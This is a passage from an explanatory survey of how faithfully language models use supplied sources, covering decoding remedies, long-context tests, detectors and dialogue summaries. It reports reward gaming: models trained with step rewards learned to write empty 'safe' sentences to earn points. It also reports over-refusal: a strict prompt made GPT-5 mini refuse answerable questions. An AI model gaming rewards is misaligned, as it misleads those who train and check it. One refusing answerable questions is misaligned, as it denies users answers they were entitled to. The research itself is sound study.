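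The method helped Qwen3 8B less, raising its score from 44.7 to 45.6, compared with 45.9 when the disabled heads were chosen at random. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3's copying being less concentrated in a few heads. Llama's largest relative gain, 70% on answers with citations, was only from 3.1 to 5.3. These scores measure task performance rather than faithfulness.

### Competition from trained-in knowledge

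A model can have the right passage in its context window and still answer from memory. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave an early Llama model a document saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two".

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested three kinds of difficult source, using about 4,900 questions:

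- In a counterfactual source, a statement contradicts common knowledge, and the faithful answer follows the source.
- In an inconsistent source, documents give different answers, and the model should report the conflict.
- In an unanswerable source, the necessary information is missing, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

Even leading models often failed to stay faithful to the source, and larger models weren't necessarily better at it. According to Bang and colleagues, models often relied on common knowledge when the source contradicted it, and gave confident wrong answers when the source lacked the information.

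In FaithEval, only the counterfactual questions directly test whether a model's memory overrides the source. A model that answers an unanswerable question may be using knowledge from training, or it may be guessing. The benchmark also doesn't test each question with both a true source and a false one, so its scores don't show how many errors the false statement caused.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) compared how faithfully models express original and altered facts. They took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made two altered versions of each, one with real names or dates swapped in and one with invented ones. Nine models then turned each set of facts into sentences in four languages. A judge model, Kimi K3, scored how faithful the sentences were from 1 to 5.

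The average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for swapped ones, so implausible input lowered it by about 0.05 points. Language had a much larger effect, with averages of 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers.

When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the penalty for swapped facts was 0.18, more than three times as large. DeepSeek also agreed much less with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.350 on a held-out sample, compared with 0.711 for Kimi. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could have reported a clear effect that came mostly from the choice of judge.

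Kimi's ratings are also biased. On the sample that people rated, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for swapped ones. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty, so it is hard to be sure that the penalty exists.

Some individual errors still came from memorized facts. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the correct year. But telling models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative hardly changed the average.

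### Why the results on conflict differ

Question answering gives a very different result. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 791 questions twice, once with an accurate passage and once with one altered to contradict world knowledge. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the passage.

| Correct answers (%) | Accurate passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
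| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4 | 34.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 88.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 89.6 | 54.2 |

Refusals account for only about four points of the 43-point drop. Gemma declined to answer 13.3% of the questions with altered passages and 8.9% of those with accurate ones.

This is also an intervention on the source, and its effect is far too large to be explained by a judge's bias of a fraction of a point. But some of the altered passages may be faulty, since none of the 39 models scored above 54.2% on them and a passage with one name changed may still contain clues to the original answer. The published scores also don't show how many wrong answers were the remembered ones.

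The two tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model that turns supplied facts into sentences doesn't need to recall anything, whereas a question can prompt a model to give the answer it learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues cite other work showing that how a task is framed changes how models handle conflicts between the supplied text and what they learned in training.

Their facts were also obscure, and a model can't answer from knowledge it doesn't have. The best model correctly classed facts as true, swapped or invented only 54.2% of the time, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because the largest models scored 4.92 on input they classed as counterfactual and 4.94 on input they classed as true.

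*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that a source more easily overrides what a model has learned about facts that never change than about facts that change over time or are in dispute. A likely reason is that the training data contains several competing answers to a disputed question, and the source adds only one more.

### Context-aware decoding

If memory is outweighing the source, one remedy is to measure its influence and subtract it. Shi and colleagues do this with context-aware decoding, which needs no extra training. Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives each one a score. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with and without the source text, and combines the scores:

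new score = (1 + a) × score with source − a × score without source

The number a sets the strength of the correction. At a = 0, the model answers as usual.

Suppose that the source supports one answer and the model remembers another:

| | Score with source | Score without source | New score at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's answer | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
| The remembered answer | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

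Without the correction, the model would choose the remembered answer, even though the source made that answer less likely and the source's answer much more likely. If these were the only two options, the correction would raise the probability of the source's answer from 38% to 68%, reversing the choice. In this example, any value of a above 0.2 changes the answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a random name in place of the right answer. With a = 1, Llama 30B gave the document's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. The method also helped with summaries, with a = 0.5. In a separate conflict test, where models had to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "Better late than early", Llama 30B's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

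In one family of models, the gains when the text conflicted with the model's memory grew with model size, which suggests that larger models relied more on memory. Because the method changes the influence of memory and the errors fall, these results are causal evidence that memory contributed to the errors. But the models date from 2023 or earlier, and most were not trained to follow instructions.

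### When the correction does harm

Context-aware decoding penalises whatever the model would have said without the source, even if it is right. Suppose that a source says a French company has its head office in Paris and a branch in Lyon, and a user asks where the head office is:

| | Score with source | Score without source | New score at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lyon | 2.6 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

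The model would have given the right answer, Paris, but the correction makes it choose Lyon. The source didn't raise the score for Paris because Paris was already a likely guess, while the mere mention of Lyon made Lyon much more likely.

On ordinary questions with unaltered documents, the method lowered the score of FLAN-T5 11B from 85.5% to 82.5% and of FLAN-T5 3B from 81.8% to 80.3%. Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5's training data included the dataset these questions come from. The other six models improved, so the method doesn't always lower scores when the source and the model's memory agree.

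The method is also risky when the source is irrelevant to the question, because it amplifies that source's influence too. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests such techniques on relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. A method tuned only on conflicting passages can seem to work better than it would in a search system that sometimes retrieves the wrong page.

*DeCoRe* (2024) instead compares two runs that both include the source, the second with the model's retrieval heads disabled, and penalises the tokens that the second run makes likely. This addresses the failure to retrieve a passage from the source more directly than it addresses the influence of the model's memory.

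### Context-Fidelity Boosting

Context-Fidelity Boosting, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a bonus to words in the source and subtracts nothing:

new score = score with source + bonus, if the token appears in the source

All other tokens keep their scores. In the first example above, a bonus of more than 0.5 would give the source's answer the highest score, unless the remembered answer also appears in the source.

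The simplest version gives every source token the same bonus. A second version increases the bonus when the source has a strong effect on the model's predictions. A third gives more of the bonus to tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with context-aware decoding and with AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts the strength of the subtraction automatically. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

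| Accuracy (%) | Source fits the model's knowledge | Source conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| AdaCAD | 48.4 | 86.5 |
| Boosting, same bonus for all source tokens | 73.1 | 34.9 |
| Boosting, bonus varies by token | 73.4 | 32.4 |

Boosting works better when the source and the model's memory agree, because it doesn't lower the score of a correct answer that the model already remembers. It does much worse when they conflict, because the remembered answer keeps its full score. To choose the better method, a system would have to detect whether the source and memory agree.

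Boosting also did well on summaries. On short summaries of BBC articles, its best version scored 66.9 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. Human raters gave it 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, against 3.82, on a mixture of news summaries and questions with conflicting sources. Boosting often beat rival methods in the main comparison, but that comparison left out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much boosting improves on an unmodified model. The three models tested were fairly old and had at most 13 billion parameters.

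Neither approach helps much if the model picks the wrong detail from the source. Both "June 12" and "June 19" appear in the workshop transcript, so a uniform bonus raises them equally. Without the transcript, the model has no particular reason to expect either date, so context-aware decoding has little to subtract. Both methods also need access to individual token scores, which companies that offer models over the internet often don't provide.

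### Rewarding the right answer for the wrong reasons

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that FaithLens also used. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that misreads the source but still answers correctly gets the full reward, so training reinforces the misreading along with the answer.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found many such cases in small reasoning models. They tested a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about news articles. A judge model rated 67.4% of its answers as faithful, but only 6% of its responses had reasoning in which every sentence was faithful. That test is strict because one unfaithful sentence, however minor, fails the whole response. When the researchers counted only the steps that mattered to the answer, the figure was 39.1%.

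To test whether these hidden errors matter, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misread details. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. This rate overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers generated five candidate questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. But it shows that a model can answer one question correctly despite misreading a detail that would make its answer to a later question unfaithful.

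They then trained the model with a reward for the final answer only. Its answers became more faithful as training went on, but its reasoning became less so. This is an intervention, and it supports the idea that such rewards can encourage unfaithful reasoning. The effect on the answers themselves varied between models:

| Faithful answers (%), average of five datasets | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Rewards for the steps as well |
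|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |

The last column covers the remedy that Nie and colleagues propose. If the final answer is wrong, every step loses a point. If it is right, the HHEM detector checks each sentence of the reasoning against the source, and the sentence gains a point if it is faithful and loses one if it is not. When HHEM finds an unfaithful sentence, the model also goes back to the sentence before it and tries again. Training can then compare two attempts that differ only from that point on.

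Models soon learned to earn points by writing safe sentences that added no information, so the researchers penalized repetition. The DeepSeek model needed to go back and try again to improve substantially. Without this step, only 67.2% of its answers were faithful, barely more than before training.

The training also made the reasoning more faithful. Among the DeepSeek model's correct answers to questions about news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A model other than HHEM, the detector used for the reward, judged these sentences, so the DeepSeek model hadn't merely learned to score well on HHEM. But Nie and colleagues trained only small models on question answering, and larger ones may respond differently.

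### Does the answer depend on the source?

An answer agrees with a source if the source supports it, and depends on the source if changing the relevant passage would change the answer. Suppose a tenant's lease requires 30 days' notice, and a model answers "30 days" because leases usually require that. The answer is faithful, and every detector described so far would pass it. But the model would also wrongly answer "30 days" if the lease required 60.

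To tell whether a model's answer depends on the source, researchers have to change the source and ask again. Zhang, Peng and colleagues paired each question with two nearly identical passages, one that contains the answer and one that lacks it. They told 39 models to answer only from the passage, or to say "I don't know" if it wasn't enough. A model passes a pair if it answers correctly from the complete passage and declines to answer from the incomplete one.

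Gemma 4 31B answered 76.5% of questions correctly when the evidence was present and declined 77.0% when it wasn't, but it did both for only 57.6% of pairs. Testing the two abilities separately therefore overstates how often the model does both.

For 35 of the 39 models, answering without evidence was the more common mistake. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer after the evidence was removed, which the researchers call knowledge leakage, and this generally increased with model size. Leakage shows that a model can answer without the passage, but not that it ignores one it has. Replacing the answer in the passage with a different one, as in the altered passages above, is a better test of whether a model ignores the passage.

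Reasoning may make models less faithful. The researchers also ran twelve Qwen models with reasoning on and off, and ten of them answered without evidence more often with it on. For Qwen3.6 27B, the rate doubled from 27.9% to 56.6%, but for Qwen3.5 9B it fell from 32.1% to 17.3%. Other families of models may behave differently.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers is part of the cause, since it often counts "I don't know" as a mistake. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they didn't compare models before and after such training.

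The choice of training examples matters. Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer when the evidence was present and decline when it was missing. In one experiment, every complete passage came with a question that required several facts, and every incomplete passage came with a simpler question. The model learned to decide whether to answer based on the type of question. It answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions that lacked evidence and declined 61.7% of the simpler ones that had it.

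That shortcut no longer worked when each training question came with both a complete and an incomplete passage. The share of pairs the model passed rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-fact questions, from 39.5% to 75.3% on simple ones, and from 19.1% to 42.4% on passages that contradicted world knowledge. Models trained on more examples of answering still answered more often without evidence, while those trained on more examples of declining refused more questions that the passage could answer.

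## What changes when the source is long?

The tenant asking about notice needs both the rule on page 12 of her ninety-page lease and the exception on page 71. The lease's length could cause a wrong answer in four ways. The model might read the middle of a document less reliably than the ends. It might confuse her notice period with the landlord's, which is in a similar clause on another page. It might be less accurate simply because there are more tokens, even if nothing in the other pages is confusing. Or it might find the rule and miss the exception because the two are far apart.

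A difference between scores on short and long documents can have several causes. Hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard rose when it switched to longer articles, for example, but the new articles were also harder. Researchers have therefore built tests that vary one thing at a time. Most of these tests ask short questions and mark the answers right or wrong, so they show whether a model can find and use a passage, but not how often it would add unsupported details to a longer answer.

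### The position of the fact

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the effect of position widely known. Models answered most accurately when the fact they needed was near the beginning or end of the input, and least accurately when it was near the middle.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four newer models for the same effect. Their source was Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about 2 million tokens long, which they condensed to ten lengths, up to each model's maximum input. They invented facts about the characters, so that a model couldn't know the answers from training, and inserted a paragraph of these facts at ten depths in the text. For each combination of length and depth, the model answered 30 questions. Some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some asked about things that weren't in the text. GPT-5 mini graded the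 answers, and a person who regraded 60 of them agreed on 59.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly all the stated facts wherever they appeared in the text. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the relevant paragraph was halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 still did worse in the middle than at either end, and its accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% there. Position therefore still affects some models, though no longer all of them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose these four fairly cheap models because companies use them to process large volumes of text.

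### Why a longer text could weaken attention

Since the weights in an attention head add up to 1, every extra token competes for a share. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of 8 and all the others have a score of 0. In a source of n tokens, the relevant token's weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

| Tokens in the source | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
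| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3% |

At 100,000 tokens, 97% of what the head passes on comes from irrelevant text. Researchers call this dilution.

Real models do better than this example, partly because their scores aren't fixed. A score of 12.6 instead of 8 would bring the weight back to 75% at 100,000 tokens, so a fairly small increase in the score can offset a source a hundred times longer. Training can also push the scores of irrelevant tokens far below zero. Models also have many heads, including the retrieval heads that copy from the source, and a few sharply focused ones may be enough. A relevant passage usually contains many tokens, and later layers can strengthen a weak signal from an earlier one.

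Dilution should do more harm when the relevant passage poorly matches the question. If the relevant token scored only 5, its weight would be 13% among 1,000 tokens and about 0.15% among 100,000. NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching"), a 2025 benchmark, tests such cases. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the sentence share no useful words.

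*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares two small models on NoLiMa and on more ordinary question answering:

| Accuracy (%) | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary questions | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary questions | 85.2 | 75.4 |

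Both models lost about half or more of their NoLiMa score but only about a tenth of their score on ordinary questions. A tenant's question about "moving out early" is more like a NoLiMa question if the lease only mentions "termination before expiry".

The paper's remedy uses the question to adjust how the model represents token positions. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. The score still fell by about half between those lengths, so the remedy improved the model's performance without making it much less sensitive to length.

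### Distracting passages

Irrelevant text does more damage if it resembles the passage the model needs. In the example above, the relevant token had 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens. If ten of the other tokens scored 7 instead of 0, its weight would fall to 20%, even though the source would be the same length. In the lease, these ten tokens could be in clauses about the landlord's notice, notice of repairs and notice of a rent increase.

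*UNREAL* (2026) tested how surrounding text affects scores on NoLiMa by keeping the relevant passage in the source and changing the passages around it. Some of these were random, and others came from a search for text similar to the question. The search results lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew as the researchers added more passages. This is a particular problem for retrieval-augmented generation, because the wrong passages a search returns tend to look relevant.

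### Length alone

To measure the effect of length alone, researchers have to make the relevant passage easy to find and keep the rest of the text from distracting the model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) started with short problems that models usually solve. They put the necessary information at the beginning, the question at the end, and filler in between.

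In a separate test, the models had to recite the information and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions when filler extended the total length to 30,000 tokens, about as often as without it. But its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%, so it was worse at using information it could still find.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank spaces. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 + 46, and the model had to find x3. Without filler, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then contradicted the source by writing that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

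In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers blocked the models from attending to any of the filler, so the only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the information and the question.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
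| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing short programs | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution can't explain these results, because the blocked tokens receive no weight. Du and colleagues relate them to a bias about positions in the text, which earlier work attributes to training. Distance between the information and the question can't be the whole explanation either. When the researchers put the blank spaces first and the information directly before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But mostly blank inputs are very unusual, so the drops may be smaller with ordinary text.

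Results for larger models are mixed. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 point on multiple-choice questions and nothing on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics and lost 3.9 on the multiple-choice questions. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but a drop that large may reflect another failure, such as not answering in the required form. The paper lists identical Claude scores for adding numbers and for writing programs, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.

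Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the relevant passages, then answer from the recited text alone in a new prompt. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so part of the gain was unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard set of questions about long inputs. The method depends on the model reciting every relevant passage. If it recites page 12 of a lease but not an exception on page 71, the second prompt will lack that exception.

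### Combining distant passages

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine facts from different places in a text. The simplest test scatters two facts among thousands of unrelated ones. For example, to name the smart wearable launched by a company based in Mumbai, a model must combine the fact that Himalaya Inc. launched FitBand with the fact, on another line, that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly in texts of up to a million characters (about 200,000 tokens). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% to 100% in texts of up to 700,000 characters. For these models, combining two plainly stated facts is nearly a solved problem when nothing else in the text resembles them.

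A harder test used 50 questions about news articles. Each required two to four facts from different articles in a source of about 240,000 characters. The models had to answer and list every line they based the answer on.

| | Correct answer | Correct answer, with all the necessary lines cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 28% |

Someone who checked only the cited lines would often be unable to confirm a correct answer. The gap doesn't mean that most of the correct answers were guesses, because a model may use a line without citing it or cite another article that reports the same fact.

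Banerjee and colleagues also adapted NoLiMa to split the evidence for an answer across two sentences. For the question "Who can't eat brandade?", the first sentence states that Stuart is vegan and the second that brandade is made with salted cod. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first sentence 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99% of the time. A model may not need the second sentence if it learned what brandade is in training, so the researchers also tried false ones, such as a statement that falafel contains minced lamb. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%. Accuracy fell more for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models, which suggests that they had relied more on what they had learned in training.

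Asking for citations sometimes improved the answers themselves. On the news questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82%, though that is only seven more questions out of 50. GPT-5 answered two more questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash one fewer. Citing a line may help for the same reason that reciting it does, since the model has to find the evidence as part of answering.

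Searching for a few passages instead of supplying the whole source can make the problem worse. For the full set of news questions, the top ten search results contained at least one necessary fact 82% of the time, but all the necessary facts only 19% of the time. On another test, where each question was about one of eleven research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.697 with all the papers and at most 0.566 with selected paragraphs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.671 and 0.539. These scores come from only 38 questions, but all five models tested did better with the longer source.

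Ebrahimzadeh and Salili studied scattered facts too. They spread ten sentences through a text of the maximum length in nine different patterns. Some patterns spread them evenly, and others concentrated them near the beginning, the middle or the end. Averaging the published results shows how scattering affected questions about stated facts:

| Correct answers at full length (%) | All facts in one paragraph | Facts scattered |
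|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 81 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 34 |

Three of the four models did clearly worse, including Gemini, which the paper describes as robust to scattering.

The paper's most dramatic result is weaker evidence. GPT-5 mini answered none of the ten questions about stated facts when the sentences were clustered tightly around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this failure "distributional collapse" and attribute it to scattering. But the model answered all ten when the sentences were spread evenly, the most scattered pattern, so the failure looks more like an effect of position. Each result also comes from one set of questions answered in a single reply, so one bad reply could produce a score of zero. The paper's significance test treats the ten answers as independent, which makes the result look more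 certain than it is.

### Telling a model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every test with two prompts. The ordinary one instructed the model to infer the most logical answer if the text didn't state one. The strict one added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up."

Their "faithfulness" score is narrower than faithfulness as defined here. It measures how often a model avoids inventing an answer when the text doesn't contain one, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. Part of the improvement with the strict prompt is unsurprising, because the ordinary prompt gave the model no explicit way to say that something was missing.

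GPT-5 mini changed the most:

| GPT-5 mini (%) | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths: stated facts | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| All lengths: inferences | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| All lengths: "faithfulness" | 74.1 | 89.8 |
| Full length: stated facts | 89 | 72 |
| Full length: inferences | 88 | 68 |
| Full length: "faithfulness" | 73 | 90 |

Across all lengths, the strict prompt raised "faithfulness" by almost 16 points and lowered accuracy on the other questions by 4 to 6. At full length, it raised "faithfulness" by 17 points but lowered accuracy by 17 points on stated facts and 20 on inferences. The model refused more often but was no better at telling which questions the text could answer. In three of the nine scattered patterns, it scored 0% on stated facts, 0% on inferences and 100% on "faithfulness", the same scores it would get by refusing every question.

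The other models reacted differently. The strict prompt raised DeepSeek V3.2's "faithfulness" from 86.7% to 91.2% across all lengths and lowered its accuracy on stated facts by less than a point. It made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone who adds such an instruction should therefore also test the model on questions that the source does answer.

### Can detectors check summaries of novels?

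Long sources are also hard for detectors, which have to find the evidence for each claim before judging it. Hiding a sentence in unrelated text is a poor test of this. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that such a sentence stands out from its surroundings and that its evidence is all in one place. Its benchmark, NoCha, instead uses pairs of similar claims about novels, one true and one false, written by people who had read the books. FABLES (2024) collected human judgments of claims in summaries of whole books.

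*LongNovel* (2026) builds on both and adds sources of different lengths. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction, half of them labelled unfaithful. There are 200 each for passages of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and 100 each for 64,000 and 100,000.

Some of the errors occurred naturally in summaries that three models wrote without being told to make mistakes. Two other models scored these summaries, and another model made the final decision. The rest of the errors were planted by models that rewrote human summaries to include mistakes such as a wrong name, number or cause. Two people checked 204 of the test summaries and agreed closely (0.902), though they saw a faithful and an unfaithful summary side by side, which is easier than judging one alone. The detectors score each summary from 0 to 5, and 3 or more counts as faithful, so a summary with a small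 error can pass.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*LongNovel* describes a general decline in performance as length increases, but DeepSeek-v4-flash improved, and Qwen3 32B was about equally poor at every length. Llama got zero because it stopped giving usable scores and instead repeated itself or wrote a new summary, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

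The smaller changes could be due to chance. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude's score at 16,000 tokens, 75.5%, is just inside its interval at 100,000. The paper gives no intervals for the two shorter lengths, but a rough calculation from the number of summaries gives an uncertainty of about 11 points either way for Claude's 8.5-point drop. DeepSeek-v4-flash's 4.5-point gain is no more certain. The difference between the two models at 100,000 tokens is better supported than either model's change with length.

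In the table, the summaries of the longest passages run to 1,500 words, compared with 900 for the shortest, so the detectors had more claims to check as well as longer passages to check them against.

Training on the benchmark's own examples helped the open models. Qwen3 32B's score at 100,000 tokens rose from 58.0% to 72.0%, even though no training passage was longer than about 32,000 tokens. The researchers made the training and test sets in the same way, so some of the gain could come from learning how planted errors are worded, as with detectors trained on HaluEval.

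They also tried checking each summary in pieces of about 75 characters. They found the most similar part of the novel for each piece and accepted the summary only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 81% to 83% at 64,000 tokens and from 74% to 75% at 100,000, both well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-v3's score fell from 68% to 51% (the paper's text gives 53%) at 64,000 tokens and from 67% to 50% at 100,000, no better than guessing.

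The number of pieces probably explains DeepSeek-v3's result, because each piece is another chance for a false alarm, as when a detector checks an answer claim by claim. A 1,200-word English summary would be split into nearly 100 pieces, and a detector that wrongly rejected 1% of pieces would reject about 60% of faithful summaries of that length.

### Summaries of hospital records

A patient's record can contain hundreds of notes, and hospitals have begun using models to summarise them. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they examined 706 summaries and found two separate problems.

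The first problem was unsupported details. A detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated, or about seven of the sixty claims in an average summary. The researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it disagreed with doctors on about 9 of 295 claims, so some of the flagged claims that Yesil Science calls fabricated may be supported. If the detector made mistakes equally often on the other summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, but five summaries are too few to establish its error rate.

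The second problem was that the tool used, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes. A summary could be faithful to the notes it drew on and still omit an allergy or diagnosis recorded elsewhere. The percentage doesn't show how often this happened, since hospital notes often repeat one another and many may not belong in a summary.

A tool can miss notes because its design keeps them from reaching the model. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health, which used the original GPT-4. The tool summarised only certain kinds of note, such as discharge summaries and emergency doctors' notes, and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary combined. If the newer tool also selects notes before passing them to its model, a model that handles long texts more reliably still won't recover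 information from the excluded notes.

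## What changes when the source is colloquial or corrupted?

A transcript can be hard to summarise because people in conversation speak in fragments, use pronouns, interrupt each other and leave out whatever the other person already knows. The software that turns speech or scanned pages into text may also get words wrong, drop them or split them.

A person can recover the words missing from a damaged source by checking the recording or the original page, but information that speakers left out of a colloquial source isn't in the recording either. Models often state as fact what speakers in colloquial text only hinted at. With damaged text, they tend to lose names, numbers and other details that the surrounding words don't reveal.

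### From a hint to a fact

Suppose that two flatmates have this exchange:

> Maya: Any luck with the landlord? Tom: Voicemail. Third time this week. Maya: And the ceiling? Tom: I've put the big pot under it.

A model might write, "Tom has called the landlord three times about a leak in the ceiling, but the landlord is ignoring him." Most readers would accept the leak, since there is little other reason to put a pot under a ceiling. The reason for the calls is less certain, because Tom may have been calling about the rent. The claim that the landlord is ignoring him is a guess. The summary presents all of this with equal confidence, so someone who hasn't seen the exchange can't tell which parts came from Tom.

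*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for a statement that the conversation makes plausible but doesn't directly support. In one example, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which neither of them says. The researchers explain why speakers leave such details out with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so they have no reason to mention it.

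One study had GPT-4 and Alpaca summarise short everyday conversations. Two linguists marked any passage that distorted the conversation or lacked support in it, and one of the researchers sorted the errors by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. Earlier work had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries, although with different annotators.

Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of those by BART, an older and smaller model. More than half of the older models' errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with 17% for the newer models. A drop in logical errors would raise the share of every other type, but by far too little to explain the rise from 1% to 38%, so the newer models did infer more.

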